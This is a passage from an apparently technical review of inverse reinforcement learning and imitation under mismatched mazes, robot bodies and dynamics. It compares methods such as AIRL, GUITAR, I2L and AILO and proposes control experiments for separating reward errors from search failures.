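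The second agent, whose recordings supplied GUITAR's starting states, learned to solve the same maze by reinforcement learning, presumably on the true reward. This is some indirect evidence about how hard the maze is when the reward is right. If that agent also began its episodes at R and had a similar amount of practice, the search was manageable, and MM's problem was the reward it had to learn from. But if it had easier starts, demonstrations or much longer training, we can infer little about MM from its success.

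### Help from an agent that had already solved the maze

In the blocked maze, GUITAR's starting states come from a policy that takes the best open route, so the coverage coefficient is about 1. The experiment therefore tests the ideal case of PSDP's older guarantee, and the result agrees with that guarantee. The experiment doesn't test the corollary about mixing expert states with mediocre ones, because none of GUITAR's starting states came from the expert and none were mediocre.

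The setup is also circular as a model of real use, because anyone who already has an agent that solves the learner's maze can use it instead of imitation. The learning curves leave out the steps this agent spent learning the maze, and counting them would make the comparison less favourable to GUITAR.

The recordings also include the second agent's actions. A clone trained only on those actions, without the expert's conflicting moves at R, might solve the maze with no discriminator and no practice. The paper includes a clone of the expert and a clone of both agents, but not this one. It would be the natural baseline, since it would show whether inverse reinforcement learning added anything beyond copying the second agent.

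Offline data were always supposed to help even if they were sub-optimal. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that came before the one with the maze experiments, proposed using such data to make learning more efficient. The later paper tests sub-optimal data, but on three walking tasks where the learner can do what the expert does. The offline data came from the expert's policy with random actions mixed in, 25% of the time for a simulated ant robot and 5% for a simulated one-legged hopper and humanoid. The learner also had less than one full episode of clean expert data, and a cloned policy walked it to its starting state instead of a direct reset.

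The extra data helped on the tasks where the cloned policy performed well. On the humanoid, that policy performed badly and the modified starts brought no visible benefit. This suggests that the quality of the offline data matters a good deal, at least when the starting states come from a policy cloned from that data. We can't tell from these results how poor the data could be and still help in the blocked maze, where even a clumsy agent would be useful if it sometimes got past D.

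Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also tested how much of the route the starting states have to cover, using the large AntMaze with no added obstacle. They split the standard recordings into those shorter than 500 steps and the rest, then started the learner from states in one group or the other. The learner did about as well with the short recordings alone as with the full set, but it failed to solve the maze with the long ones. The states in the short recordings lie closer to the goals, so incomplete coverage can be enough in practice, even though the theory's coverage coefficient may then be infinite. The failure with the long recordings shows that starting states can be poor even when they come from the learner's own maze. Both findings make it harder to guess how the learner would have done in the blocked maze with anything other than the best starting states.

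### The missing control runs

The central comparison in the blocked maze still holds. With the same expert data, discriminator and algorithm, typical runs failed or succeeded depending on the starting states. In this maze and with this reward, starting the learner on a route it can take works better than starting it at the true beginning or on the expert's route. The paper does not include the runs needed to support the explanation based on exploration or the broader claim that such starts would help in realistic cases.

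| Run in the blocked maze | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, starts at R | MM's learned reward was the main obstacle | Search or walking was too hard from R, even with a correct reward |
| GUITAR with a full-view discriminator | Good starts are enough without the hint about x | GUITAR needed the hint |
| GUITAR with starts from an agent that seldom gets across | The method can help before anyone has solved the maze | It may need recordings of a near-perfect agent |
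| Clone of the second agent alone | The recordings already contained a usable solution | Practice and a learned reward added something cloning could not |

The run with the true reward would test the authors' explanation most directly. It would need a companion run from GUITAR's starts, because the ant receives the true reward only once it has crossed the threshold, which could make that reward harder to learn from than one that rises with x. If training worked from GUITAR's starts but failed from R, exploration would be the best explanation for MM's failure.

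The outcome with a full view is hard to predict. In the two-corridor maze, a reward player with such a view sometimes made waiting at the start more attractive than the open route. The blocked AntMaze is slightly easier because the ant can still reach B and C from the far side of G. Rewarding those cells could draw the ant through the lower corridor and past the goal, even though they are in the wrong corridor. A reward on A would not help, because the learner cannot reach A.

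The run with poorer starts could use an early version of the second agent, saved when it got across in perhaps one episode out of ten and stayed near R in the others. As in the two-corridor maze, the coverage coefficient would be large but finite, so PSDP's guarantee would still apply, but with much less tolerance for search errors.

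## Tests in which the learner's body, actions or senses differ from the expert's

A change in the learner's body or physics tends to alter almost every step a little and rarely rules out a whole route, whereas a wall in a maze closes one passage and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a robot with stiff hips may still walk where the expert walked, but it cannot do so in the expert's posture.

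Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball. If it can't jump as high as a person, it should learn a layup instead. They also describe a robot arm that can bring a peg close to a hole but has no sense of touch, so it can't insert it the way a person would.

In the maze tests, learners did better when the reward depended only on the state and when they started from states on a route they could take. Researchers have also tried both ideas on learners with altered bodies.

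### The disabled ant

Fu and colleagues ran their frozen-reward test on the shifting point-mass maze and also on a changed body. The expert was a simulated four-legged ant running forwards. After learning a reward from it, they disabled and shrank the ant's two front legs and trained a new policy on the frozen reward.

| Reward or policy | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
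| AIRL reward, state-only | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

The healthy ant runs sideways. With AIRL's state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn towards the direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs, a gait that none of the demonstrations showed. With the alternatives, including AIRL with a state-action reward, the disabled ant did not move forwards.

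This agrees with the maze result about state-only rewards, but in the maze the learned reward was nearly as good as the true one, while here it gave only 41% of the true reward's score. Some of the loss may be unrelated to the injury, since state-only AIRL also fell short in an ordinary imitation test on a healthy ant, scoring 1,089 against the expert's 1,538. An ant's state also includes its joint angles, so a state-only reward can still favour the healthy ant's postures, much as a reward in a maze can favour the expert's corridor.

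The search is easier than in a maze with a detour because any policy that moves the ant forwards slightly faster receives slightly more reward, and the ant never has to move away from its goal first. The test therefore gives useful evidence about the reward but little about exploration.

### An attempt to repeat it

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) used the same ant to test their method, *f-IRL*. The method did worst of all in one replication of the shifting maze. f-IRL trains the learner on the current reward, then uses a discriminator to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the learner does. It raises the reward along trajectories through states that the learner visits too rarely. The reward depends only on the state.

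On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and an older maximum-entropy method scored 145.5. Three different algorithms for learning a state-only reward scored between 130 and 146, which suggests that the form of the reward matters more than the algorithm.

The comparison with AIRL is weaker than it looks because Ni and colleagues could not match AIRL's published score in their own runs and reported the published score instead. They also give GAIL's score as −29.9, which is its score in the point-mass maze. Its score with the ant was −58.8, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion. An appendix gives f-IRL a score of 232.5, but this is its best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, compared with the other methods' earlier scores.

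These experiments also bear on whether the algorithm SAC harms the learned reward. Ni and colleagues' version of AIRL used SAC and failed even to imitate a healthy ant. But f-IRL and the maximum-entropy method also used SAC, and their rewards transferred. If SAC caused that failure, the problem was probably its combination with AIRL.

f-IRL may have coped better with the injured ant than with the moved wall because the healthy ant's states mostly lie further forwards, where the disabled ant can go too, and not in a closed passage.

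### GUITAR's altered ant and humanoid

To test GUITAR, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues changed the ranges of several of the learner's joints. The learner practises in this altered body from the start, just as it practised in the blocked AntMaze from the start.

| Robot | Joint | Expert's range | Learner's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Both hips, around one axis | −25° to 5° | 0° to 30° |
| Humanoid | Left knee | −160° to −2° | −100° to 50° |
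| Ant | All hips | −30° to 30° | −20° to 40° |
| Ant | Front ankles | 30° to 70° | 40° to 80° |
| Ant | Back ankles | −70° to −30° | −60° to −20° |

They also enlarged the humanoid's right thigh by 50%, its right foot by 33% and its left lower arm by 29%, and the ant's leg segments by 38%. Most joints have about the same range of motion as before, but centered on a different angle. The learner can therefore make some movements that the expert cannot, such as bending the humanoid's left knee the wrong way.

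The expert data were 100,000 state-action pairs from the normal body. A second agent, trained in the altered body, supplied another 100,000 pairs for GUITAR's starting states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues left out FILTER, which starts from the expert's states, because the altered robot cannot take up the expert's postures. For example, the learner cannot move its hip to −20° as the expert can.

This reason is stronger for the humanoid than for the ant. The humanoid's old and new hip ranges overlap by only 5 of their 30 degrees, while the ant's ranges overlap by 50 of 60 degrees at each hip and 30 of 40 at each ankle. If the ant's eight joint angles were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the modified ant could still reach about 15% of the expert's postures. Real gaits don't meet those assumptions, but a version of FILTER that used only the reachable postures would have been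 worth trying.

It could also have been included by having a clone of the expert lead the learner to its starting states, as on the ordinary walking tasks. The clone might stumble in an altered body, but it could reach only postures that the body allows.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that learning improves when the start states better cover the best realizable policy. The experiments with altered bodies don't compare such starts with expert starts, because they don't include FILTER. They also share a weakness with the blocked-maze experiment, because the second agent had already learned to walk in the learner's body.

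### When every step gives the learner away

A discriminator that receives joint angles can distinguish the expert from the learner by a hip angle of −20°. Changed physics can cause the same problem at every step. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng explain this in *Imitation Learning from Observations Under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) for methods that match *state transitions*, or pairs of consecutive states. These methods are useful when the recordings contain no actions, as with motion capture. One of them, GAIfO, is a version of GAIL whose discriminator receives the current and next states.

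In one example, an expert crosses a grid diagonally from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, but the learner can move only horizontally and vertically. A sensible learner would take a staircase path through every cell the expert visited. Because it can't make any of the expert's diagonal moves, a discriminator that takes transitions as input can perfectly distinguish the learner from the expert.

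GAIL and GAIfO try to reduce the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the expert's distribution p and the learner's distribution q:

$$D_{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

If p and q do not overlap, then m is half of p wherever p is positive and half of q wherever q is positive. Both terms are then ½ log 2, so the divergence is log 2, its maximum, for every such learner. The staircase therefore scores no better than running along the bottom edge. The ideal discriminator gives every learner transition the same minimal reward, so the learner cannot use the reward to work out which way to go.

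A discriminator that takes single states as input does better here. If the expert's diagonal is five cells long, the staircase passes through nine cells, including all five that the expert visited, while the bottom edge shares only one cell with the expert's path.

A wall is less damaging in this respect than changed gravity, which could make every transition slightly wrong. In the closed two-corridor maze, a learner that goes down still waits at G as the expert did, so for half of its time even a perfect discriminator can't tell it from the expert. But a learner under changed gravity can nearly reproduce the expert's transitions, whereas it can't come close to reproducing a step through a wall. The remedies below use these approximate matches.

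### Imitating the learner's own best attempts

*State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) presents I2L (indirect imitation learning), a method that avoids comparing the learner with behaviour it cannot perform.

1. Run the learner's current policy in its own environment.
2. Train a *critic* that gives high values to states where the expert spends more time than the learner's stored trajectories do, and low values to states where it spends less.
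3. Average the critic's values over each trajectory, and store the five trajectories with the highest averages.
4. Use AIRL to imitate the stored trajectories as if they were the expert's, then repeat.

The learner produced the stored trajectories itself, so they are all possible, and they include the actions that AIRL needs. The method rests on this inequality:

$$\mathbb E_{\rho^*}[f]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\tilde\rho}[f]-L\,W_1(\rho^*,\tilde\rho)$$

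Here ρ* is the expert's distribution over states and actions, ρ̃ is that of the stored trajectories, f is the function AIRL learns, and L limits how steeply f can change. W₁ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it shrinks as near misses get nearer. When the stored trajectories are close to the expert's, f has nearly the same average on both, so the learner can use them in the expert's place. (Because the recordings contain no actions, the working version measures the distance between states only.)

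Gangwani and Peng halved gravity, doubled the robot's density or tripled the friction in its joints. The learner had one expert recording of 1,000 states, and the scores are averages over eight runs.

| Robot and change | GAIfO | I2L |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, no change | 5,082 | 5,240 |
| Half-Cheetah, half gravity | 1,518 | 4,155 |
| Half-Cheetah, double density | −234 | 3,975 |
| Hopper, no change | 2,121 | 2,751 |
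| Hopper, half gravity | 1,683 | 2,566 |
| Hopper, triple friction | 876 | 2,084 |
| Ant, no change | 3,452 | 3,320 |
| Ant, half gravity | 594 | 1,617 |

The methods performed similarly when the learner's physics matched the expert's, but I2L's performance dropped much less when they differed. I2L also generally beat the original GAIL and AIRL, even though those methods were given the expert's actions, which are of little use under different physics.

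But transition matching does not always fail. GAIfO scored 3,667 on the ant with doubled density, slightly more than on the normal ant, and it also improved on a walking robot with extra friction. A real discriminator is a smooth function fitted to limited data, so it can still give some guidance when an ideal one would give none.

It is also hard to tell how much of I2L's remaining loss was avoidable. On the low-gravity ant, I2L scored 1,617, while the expert scored 4,800 in its own environment. Gangwani and Peng trained agents on the true reward in the altered environments, but only to check their inequality. Those agents' scores would have been a better benchmark than the expert's, as scores of this kind were for the disabled ant.

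### An advisor in the learner's environment

The 2022 method, AILO, trains an extra policy called the *advisor*. In each state the expert visited, the advisor looks for the action that brings the learner closest to the expert's next state. The learner then imitates the advisor.

1. Before practice starts, train a network to score how much any transition resembles the expert's. The score is near 1 for the expert's own transitions and falls gradually for less similar ones.
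2. Run the learner in its own environment.
3. Update the learned reward so that it favours the expert's states, paired with the advisor's actions, over what the learner did.
4. Train the learner on this reward.
5. Train the advisor to choose actions whose results score well in step 1, then return to step 2.

Step 5 would normally require starting the learner in the expert's states. Gangwani and colleagues avoid this by reusing the learner's own practice data and giving more weight to states that the expert visited often. As a result, the advisor learns little about expert states that the learner hasn't come near.

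The advisor looks only one step ahead and was trained only on the expert's states. On the diagonal grid, it can suggest going right or up from a diagonal cell, but it gives no useful advice in the cell where the learner lands. The learner has to work out how to get back to the diagonal, and its reward encourages this. On the walking robot with doubled mass, the advisor alone reached 7% of the expert's score and the learner reached 50%.

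Gangwani and colleagues tested five simulated robots under doubled mass, halved gravity or doubled joint friction, with six runs each. AILO learned noticeably faster than the alternatives in about half of the cases and was comparable to the best of them in most others. GAIfO learned nothing useful on the heavy walking robot. VAIL, which matches single states and limits how much information its discriminator can use, did better than GAIfO, as expected from the grid example. No method made much progress with the low-gravity ant or the heavy humanoid.

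Neither I2L nor AILO would be a safe choice in the blocked AntMaze. The expert goes up from the start R, but the learner has to go down to D, across through E and F, and up to the goal G. Suppose an episode has ten steps and we count distance in cells, ignoring walls. The Wasserstein distance from the expert is 1.8 if the learner waits at R, 2.7 if it goes down to D and stops, 1.2 if it gets as far as F, and 0.6 if it completes the route. I2L's measure therefore favours completing the route but penalises the first move towards it. AILO's advisor has the same problem, because staying at R leaves the learner one cell from where the expert went next, while going down leaves it two cells away.

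Both methods assume that the learner makes progress when it behaves much as the expert does. This is reasonable when gravity changes, but not when the only open route initially leads away from the expert's.

### Different sets of actions

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, look more than one step ahead. Their learner has different actions from the expert and sees only the expert's states. Because it also receives the true reward, this is ordinary reinforcement learning guided by recordings of the expert, and it doesn't test whether the learner can infer a reward.

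The method, HA-DIIQN, compares each of the expert's transitions with the learner's experience. If the learner has never done anything similar, the method marks the transition as infeasible and looks for a *bridge*, a path in the learner's stored experience that starts near the same state and later rejoins the expert's route. The method keeps the shortest bridge and teaches the learner its first action. The weight given to this action depends on the action's estimated value and how much the learner has trained in that area.

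Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested the method in two mazes. In the 2D maze, the expert and learner shared some moves. In the point maze, both pushed a ball, the expert along the axes of the maze and the learner only diagonally, so the only action they shared was doing nothing. The recordings came from several mediocre experts, and each result is an average over ten runs.

| Method | 2D maze: steps to reach the best score | Point maze: final reward |
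|---|---|---|
| No recordings (DQN) | 121,000 | 0.83 after about 300,000 steps |
| Recordings, no bridges (DIIQN) | 90,000 | 0.83 after about 300,000 steps |
| Recordings and bridges (HA-DIIQN) | 43,000 | 0.95 after 211,000 steps |

The middle row shows why the bridges matter. Without them, the recordings helped the learner somewhat when its action set overlapped with the expert's, but not at all when the two sets were disjoint. Adding the bridges let the learner benefit even when it could not copy any of the expert's steps.

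The expert's corridors were still open to the learner, though. Two diagonal pushes can cancel each other's sideways motion and move the ball straight ahead, so most bridges can probably be short. In the closed two-corridor maze, the only bridge from S runs through the whole lower corridor and meets the expert at G, five moves later. HA-DIIQN could use this bridge, and unlike I2L and AILO, it would not penalize a first move that leads away from the expert. But the bridge has to be in the learner's stored experience, so if every episode starts at S, the learner must already have crossed the lower corridor once by exploring.

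### An expert who sees more

A learner with poorer senses may be able to carry out every action the expert took but not know when to take each one. We can add this problem to the two-corridor maze by placing a wall at the far end of one of the two corridors, chosen at random in each episode. The expert can see from S which corridor is closed, but the learner can't, and an agent that enters a corridor can't turn back. We also add a third corridor, which is six cells long and always open.

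The expert always picks the open short corridor and earns 5. To the learner, the expert seems to go up half the time and down half the time for no reason. A learner that copies these proportions gets stuck in half its episodes. It would do better to take the long corridor, which the expert never uses.

| Policy | Average true reward | Worst-case gap to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 | 0 |
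| Learner guesses between the short corridors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Learner takes the long corridor | 3 | 6 |

The last column allows any reward between 0 and 1 on each cell. Against a learner in the long corridor, the reward player can put 1 on all the short-corridor cells and on G, which gives a gap of 4 + 2 = 6. A learner that minimises its worst-case gap therefore guesses, although guessing earns less. If only G could carry a reward, the gap would be 2.5 for guessing and 2 for the long corridor, and the learner would choose the long corridor. As with the blocked corridor, the outcome depends on whether the reward class includes rewards for being where the expert was, and more recordings would not help.

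Weihs and colleagues (2021) call the loss caused by such hidden information the *imitation gap*, using the term more narrowly than the first section does. They propose relying less on imitation, and more on the true reward, when the learner can't tell what the expert would do. Walsman and colleagues (2023) call experts with hidden information "impossibly good". Both papers' methods need a reward signal as well as the recordings, and inverse reinforcement learning doesn't normally have one.

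Another remedy is to change the expert's route to suit the learner. Messikommer and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the expert to avoid behaviour that the learner cannot imitate. In the example, suppose the expert is penalised whenever the learner would have chosen a different corridor. If the learner guesses, this happens half the time, so a penalty of more than 4 reduces the expert's average reward from the short corridors to less than 3. The long corridor gives the expert the full 3 once the learner has learned to copy that route, so the expert does better to take it. The expert's reward then falls from 5 to 3, but the learner's rises from 2.5 to 3.

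This requires an expert we can retrain, such as a simulated one. If the recordings are of people, those people would have to demonstrate again using only what the robot can see.

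## How the design of a maze test decides what it can show

A maze is easier to control than a robot's body, but a researcher who closes a route must still decide when to close it, where episodes start and how to score the learner. Depending on those decisions, a failure may indicate a wrong reward or a failed search for a route, or its cause may be unclear.

### The standard mazes

Many of these experiments use mazes from *D4RL* (2020), a collection of recordings for reinforcement learning. They are still in use. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), for example, uses AntMaze datasets with a million transitions each.

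According to the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, the agent in the current version of the simpler maze pushes a ball along two axes ten times a second. In AntMaze, the agent sets eight joint torques on a four-legged robot twenty times a second. By default, both environments give a reward of 1 within half a metre of the goal and 0 elsewhere.

A map is a list of rows in which 1 is a wall, 0 is free floor, "r" is a possible start and "g" is a possible goal. The two-corridor maze needs five rows:

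```
[[1,  1,  1, 1,  1,  1],
 [1,  0,  0, 0,  0,  1],
 [1, "r", 1, 1, "g", 1],
 [1,  0,  0, 0,  0,  1],
 [1,  1,  1, 1,  1,  1]]
```

Both environments accept such a list through an argument called `maze_map`. To close the upper corridor to the learner, change the first 0 in the second row to 1. (The other three upper cells then form a dead end beyond the goal, as in the blocked AntMaze.)

The standard U-shaped map has only one route, so any new wall cuts off the goal. The medium map works better because it contains a loop. The shortest route from the top-left corner to the goal near the bottom-right takes 11 moves. Changing the fourth entry of the fourth row to a wall closes that route, and the next shortest takes 17.

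*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) offers larger mazes and more varied recordings. In one maze, teleporters send the agent to a random exit, and one of the three exits is a dead end. A method that learns distances between states reached its goals 86% of the time in an ordinary point-mass maze and 4% of the time in the teleporter maze of the same size. Such a maze would be a useful test for AIRL, whose guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics. But no OGBench task changes the dynamics between training and test, so a researcher who wants to block a route at test time has to add that change.

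### Faults that can look like results

Some failures and successes come from errors in the simulator. The Farama Foundation's version history for AntMaze lists two errors that version 4 corrected. One made the sparse reward always zero, so a control run on the true reward would have failed with any algorithm. The other let the ant start inside the goal's radius, where it succeeds without moving.

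A user, abagaria, in *[Bug Report] Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, reported a more worrying fault for blocked-route tests, which is that the ant could pass through walls in version 5. It did so rarely at first, but learned to do it more reliably while training with a bonus for novelty. One of its paths entered the wall near the start and came out near the goal. This is a single report, but an ant that did the same in a blocked corridor would appear to have solved the maze. Plotting the ant's positions, as this user did, would reveal this.

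The rule for ending an episode can also reveal the goal. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that termination in AntMaze implies success, so it compares its method only with others that use the same information. The problem is worse when the learner has to infer the reward. Suppose episodes in the two-corridor maze end at G, and the learned reward is −1 everywhere. Going down without delay gives a total of −5 and waiting gives −10, so the learner heads for G. With a reward of +1 everywhere, it would wait. The first reward would pass a moved-wall test and the second would fail it, though neither contains any information about what the expert wanted.

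Running every episode for a fixed number of steps solves this problem. In the Farama mazes, the `continuing_task` setting keeps the episode going after the agent reaches the goal, and the goal stays in place if the map has only one goal cell.

### Six choices

The table compares three of the designs from earlier sections.

| Choice | Moved wall (Fu and colleagues) | Random mazes (Villin and colleagues) | Blocked corridor (Espinosa-Dice and colleagues) |
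|---|---|---|---|
| When the wall changes | After reward learning | Between demonstrations | Before the learner's first practice |
| Overlap between routes | Little beyond start and goal | Varies | Start and goal only |
| What the reward can depend on | State, or state and action | Cell and action | x-position |
| Where training episodes start | True start | No practice needed | True start, expert's states or open route |
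| Does it need free resets? | No | No | Yes, for two of the three interactive methods |
| Benchmark for the score | Policy trained on the true reward | Best policy in each maze | 0.9, against the expert's 1.0 |

If the wall moves after reward learning, the reward is frozen and its faults show up in the score. If the wall is there from the start, the reward and the policy change together, which is closer to real use but makes failures harder to explain. A researcher can get some benefits of both designs by saving the reward from a blocked-corridor run and training a new policy on it.

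The overlap between the routes determines how much of the learner's task the expert's recordings cover. In the medium map, the learner's detour can include ten of the expert's twelve cells, plus eight new ones. Starting the learner from the expert's states would teach it everything except those eight cells. A learner is much more likely to cross a gap of eight cells by chance than a gap of eighty, even though in theory a single missing cell makes the coverage coefficient infinite. A series of maps with increasingly long detours would show how large a gap each method can tolerate.

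The discriminator's input depends partly on the software. In PointMaze, the standard observation includes the ball's coordinates. In the Farama Foundation's AntMaze, the ant's x- and y-coordinates are in a separate field, and the main observation describes only its height, orientation, joints and velocities. A discriminator trained on that observation alone could learn how the expert walks but not where it goes. It would be unable to distinguish between the two corridors, which is helpful, but also unable to distinguish the goal from the rest of the maze.

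In the blocked AntMaze, the experimenter gives the learner a hint by restricting the discriminator's input to the x-position. OGBench offers a similar kind of help openly, in separate versions of its tasks that give the goal as bare coordinates, to show whether a method fails because it cannot pick out the relevant information. A blocked-route test could likewise include one run with the hint and one without.

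Both Farama mazes let the user choose a starting cell for each episode, and the simulator adds up to a quarter of a metre of noise in each direction. The experimenter can therefore start the learner in every cell of the lower corridor without first training a second agent to solve the maze, which was the circular step in the blocked-corridor experiment. However, the experimenter must know where the open route is, and choosing a cell does not specify the ant's joint angles or speed, as a full recorded state would.

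OGBench's recordings could supply starting states of different quality. One set comes from an agent that travels between random goals, another contains only short trips of up to four cells, and a third comes from an agent that changes direction at random every ten steps. The random recordings are a poor source of actions. In the large AntMaze, the method that did best on the first set had a success rate of 91% there but only 4% on the third. But a learner that practises for itself needs only the states, and the random recordings cover a wide area. They would therefore be good for testing whether low-quality data are enough, provided the researcher removes any states inside the new wall.

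The learner's score should be measured against a benchmark that accounts for the wall. Suppose an episode in the medium map lasts 30 moves and each step at the goal earns 1. The expert earns 19 by the short route, and the learner can earn at most 13 by the detour. Measured against the expert, a perfect learner scores 68%. A simple success rate gives both 100%, but it would also give 100% to a learner that wandered for 28 moves before reaching the goal. Dividing the learner's reward by the most it could have earned avoids both problems, but requires calculating that maximum.

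### Which starting states matter

Starting states can matter even when no route is blocked. In the large AntMaze, as described earlier, training succeeded when the starting states came from short recordings and failed when they came from long ones. The discriminator learned from the same standard recordings in both cases, so only the starting states differed. Earlier work found that inverse reinforcement learning also fails in this maze if episodes begin only at the true start.

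Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest a practical reason this matters. When a robot picks something up, many ways of moving its arm through free space are good enough, but contact with the object is difficult, so practicing the contact may be worth more.

The states in the short recordings are closer to the goals, which could explain the result. If the last 100 steps of a recording are close to the goal, they make up half of a 200-step recording but only a tenth of a 1,000-step one. A learner that starts from states in the long recordings would then begin near the goal one-fifth as often, and PSDP's argument depends on learning the end of the route first. But the two groups may also differ in size and in which parts of the maze they cover. According to *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, recorded segments in these datasets need not be complete episodes,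 so length is an imperfect guide to distance from the goal. A more decisive test would draw equal numbers of states from each group, matched by distance to the goal. If the difference disappeared, distance would be the likely cause.

The test also assumes expert realizability, meaning that the learner could follow the policy behind the recordings. Even the unmodified benchmark probably doesn't strictly satisfy this. For the current AntMaze datasets, the Farama Foundation says that a planner chose a series of waypoints and a trained policy walked the ant from one to the next. The controller kept track of which waypoints it had reached, so its action depended on more than the current state. *D4RL* says its own AntMaze recordings also came from policies of this kind. This misspecification is mild and need not reduce the reward, because a rich enough policy that depends on the state and the time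 step can match the same state distribution.

### Measuring exploration directly

When a learner never reaches the goal, its reward score does not show how close it came. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) therefore reports two other measures for AntMaze: the percentage of states the ant covered and its smallest distance to the goal. For point-mass mazes, the paper plots the probability of having reached the goal by each step.

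Caron and colleagues compared ordinary SAC with three variants. One added an exploration bonus, one planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics, and one did both. Over ten runs in each of two AntMaze layouts, only the variant that did both reached the goal. It needed about 7,300 steps in the small maze and 15,200 in the large one, assuming the point in the published "7.281" marks thousands, as it does elsewhere in the paper. In the point-mass mazes, planning without the bonus helped little. Because the four learners covered every combination of the two changes, the researchers could conclude that the benefit came mainly from using them together.

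The measures need careful interpretation in a maze with a detour, because coverage can be high even when the learner fails. In another of their tests, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, a random policy covered about 90% of the states in 10,000 steps but never solved the task.

Straight-line distance to the goal can be misleading when a wall blocks the direct route, though it makes sense in the open ant mazes that Caron and colleagues used. In the blocked AntMaze, the start and the goal are two cells apart with a wall between them, and the learner's first correct move takes it about 2.2 cells from the goal. By this measure, an ant leaning against the wall would look better than one that has started along the open route. The optional dense reward in AntMaze is the negative of this distance, so it has the same fault and would be a poor choice of true reward for a control run.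 The number of moves left along the open route is a better measure because it falls from four to three with the first correct move.

### Testing a reward without training a policy

Unlike large benchmarks, the diagnostic suite DERAIL (2020) uses small tasks that each test one aspect of reward or imitation learning. A failure on one of these tasks has fewer possible causes than a failure in AntMaze, where the learner also has to walk. The two-corridor maze would fit well in such a suite.

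EPIC, a distance between reward functions published the same year, requires no search. It removes any shaping and then measures how closely two rewards agree over a chosen set of transitions, much like Skalse and Abate's distance. Its developers tested it on rewards learned in a point-mass maze. They compared the distances with the performance of policies trained on those rewards, both in the original maze and after a wall had moved.

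When a route is closed, the distance between the learned and true rewards depends heavily on which transitions are chosen. The learned reward from an earlier section gives 1 at G and −2 on each lower cell. If the transitions come only from the expert's route, this reward agrees with the true one and the distance is 0. The distance can reveal the fault only if the set includes the lower corridor. Computing it also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to test a method, but a learner in the field can't.

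### Crossing two rewards with two sets of starts

Caron and colleagues' approach of testing every combination also works for the question of whether the reward or the search is at fault.

1. Learn a reward from the expert's recordings and freeze it.
2. In the closed maze, train one policy on the true reward and one on the frozen reward, starting every episode at the true start.
3. Train another two policies on the same two rewards, this time starting from states all along the open route, including the true start.
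4. Test all four from the true start, and count how many seeds reach the goal.

The frozen reward must be the same in both runs. In the blocked AntMaze, each method trained its own discriminator against its own behaviour, so MM and GUITAR may have differed in their rewards as well as their starts.

The run with the true reward and open-route starts should be the easiest, so it serves as a check on the experiment. If it fails, the researcher can learn little about the learned reward from the other runs and should look for a fault in the algorithm, the starting states or the simulator. If it fails but the true reward works from the true start, the added starts are probably causing the failure. The table applies only if this run succeeds.

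| True reward, true start | Learned reward, true start | Learned reward, open route | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Neither reward nor search is a problem |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The learned reward is wrong |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The search is too hard, but the learned reward is good enough |
| Works | Fails | Works | The learned reward is usable but harder to learn from than the true one |
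| Fails | Works | Works | The learned reward guides the search better than the true one |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The search is hard and the learned reward is wrong |
| Either | Works | Fails | The added starts hurt under the learned reward, or the result is chance |

Experimenters can use the two-corridor maze to produce several of these patterns. At first, a learner that chooses at random between waiting and moving forward reaches G in half of its ten-step episodes, so search is easy. If the learned reward is 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, all four runs should succeed. If it is also −2 on each lower cell, waiting at S earns more reward than taking the lower route, so both runs on the learned reward should fail, wherever they start.

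If each corridor is lengthened to 40 cells and the episode to 50 steps, the same random learner has to move forward 41 times in 49 attempts, which happens in about one episode in a million. With the correct learned reward, both runs from the true start should fail and both runs from the open route should succeed. With the penalty on the lower cells, only the run that combines the true reward with open-route starts should succeed. Corridor length changes the difficulty of the search and the penalty changes the reward, so a researcher can vary both to check that the design distinguishes a hard search from a wrong reward before using it on a robot.

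Each published experiment covers part of this grid. The moved-wall tests compare the true and learned rewards from the true start. Where the learned reward failed, starting the learner on the open route would show whether the reward was wrong or just harder to learn from. AIRL's state-action reward penalises the first steps of the open route, so it would probably fail from either set of starts.

The blocked AntMaze provides the other comparison, between two sets of starts under a learned reward. The learner succeeded only from the starts on the open route. If the true reward also works from those starts, two rows of the table remain possible, and the control run suggested earlier, with the true reward and the true start, would show which one applies.
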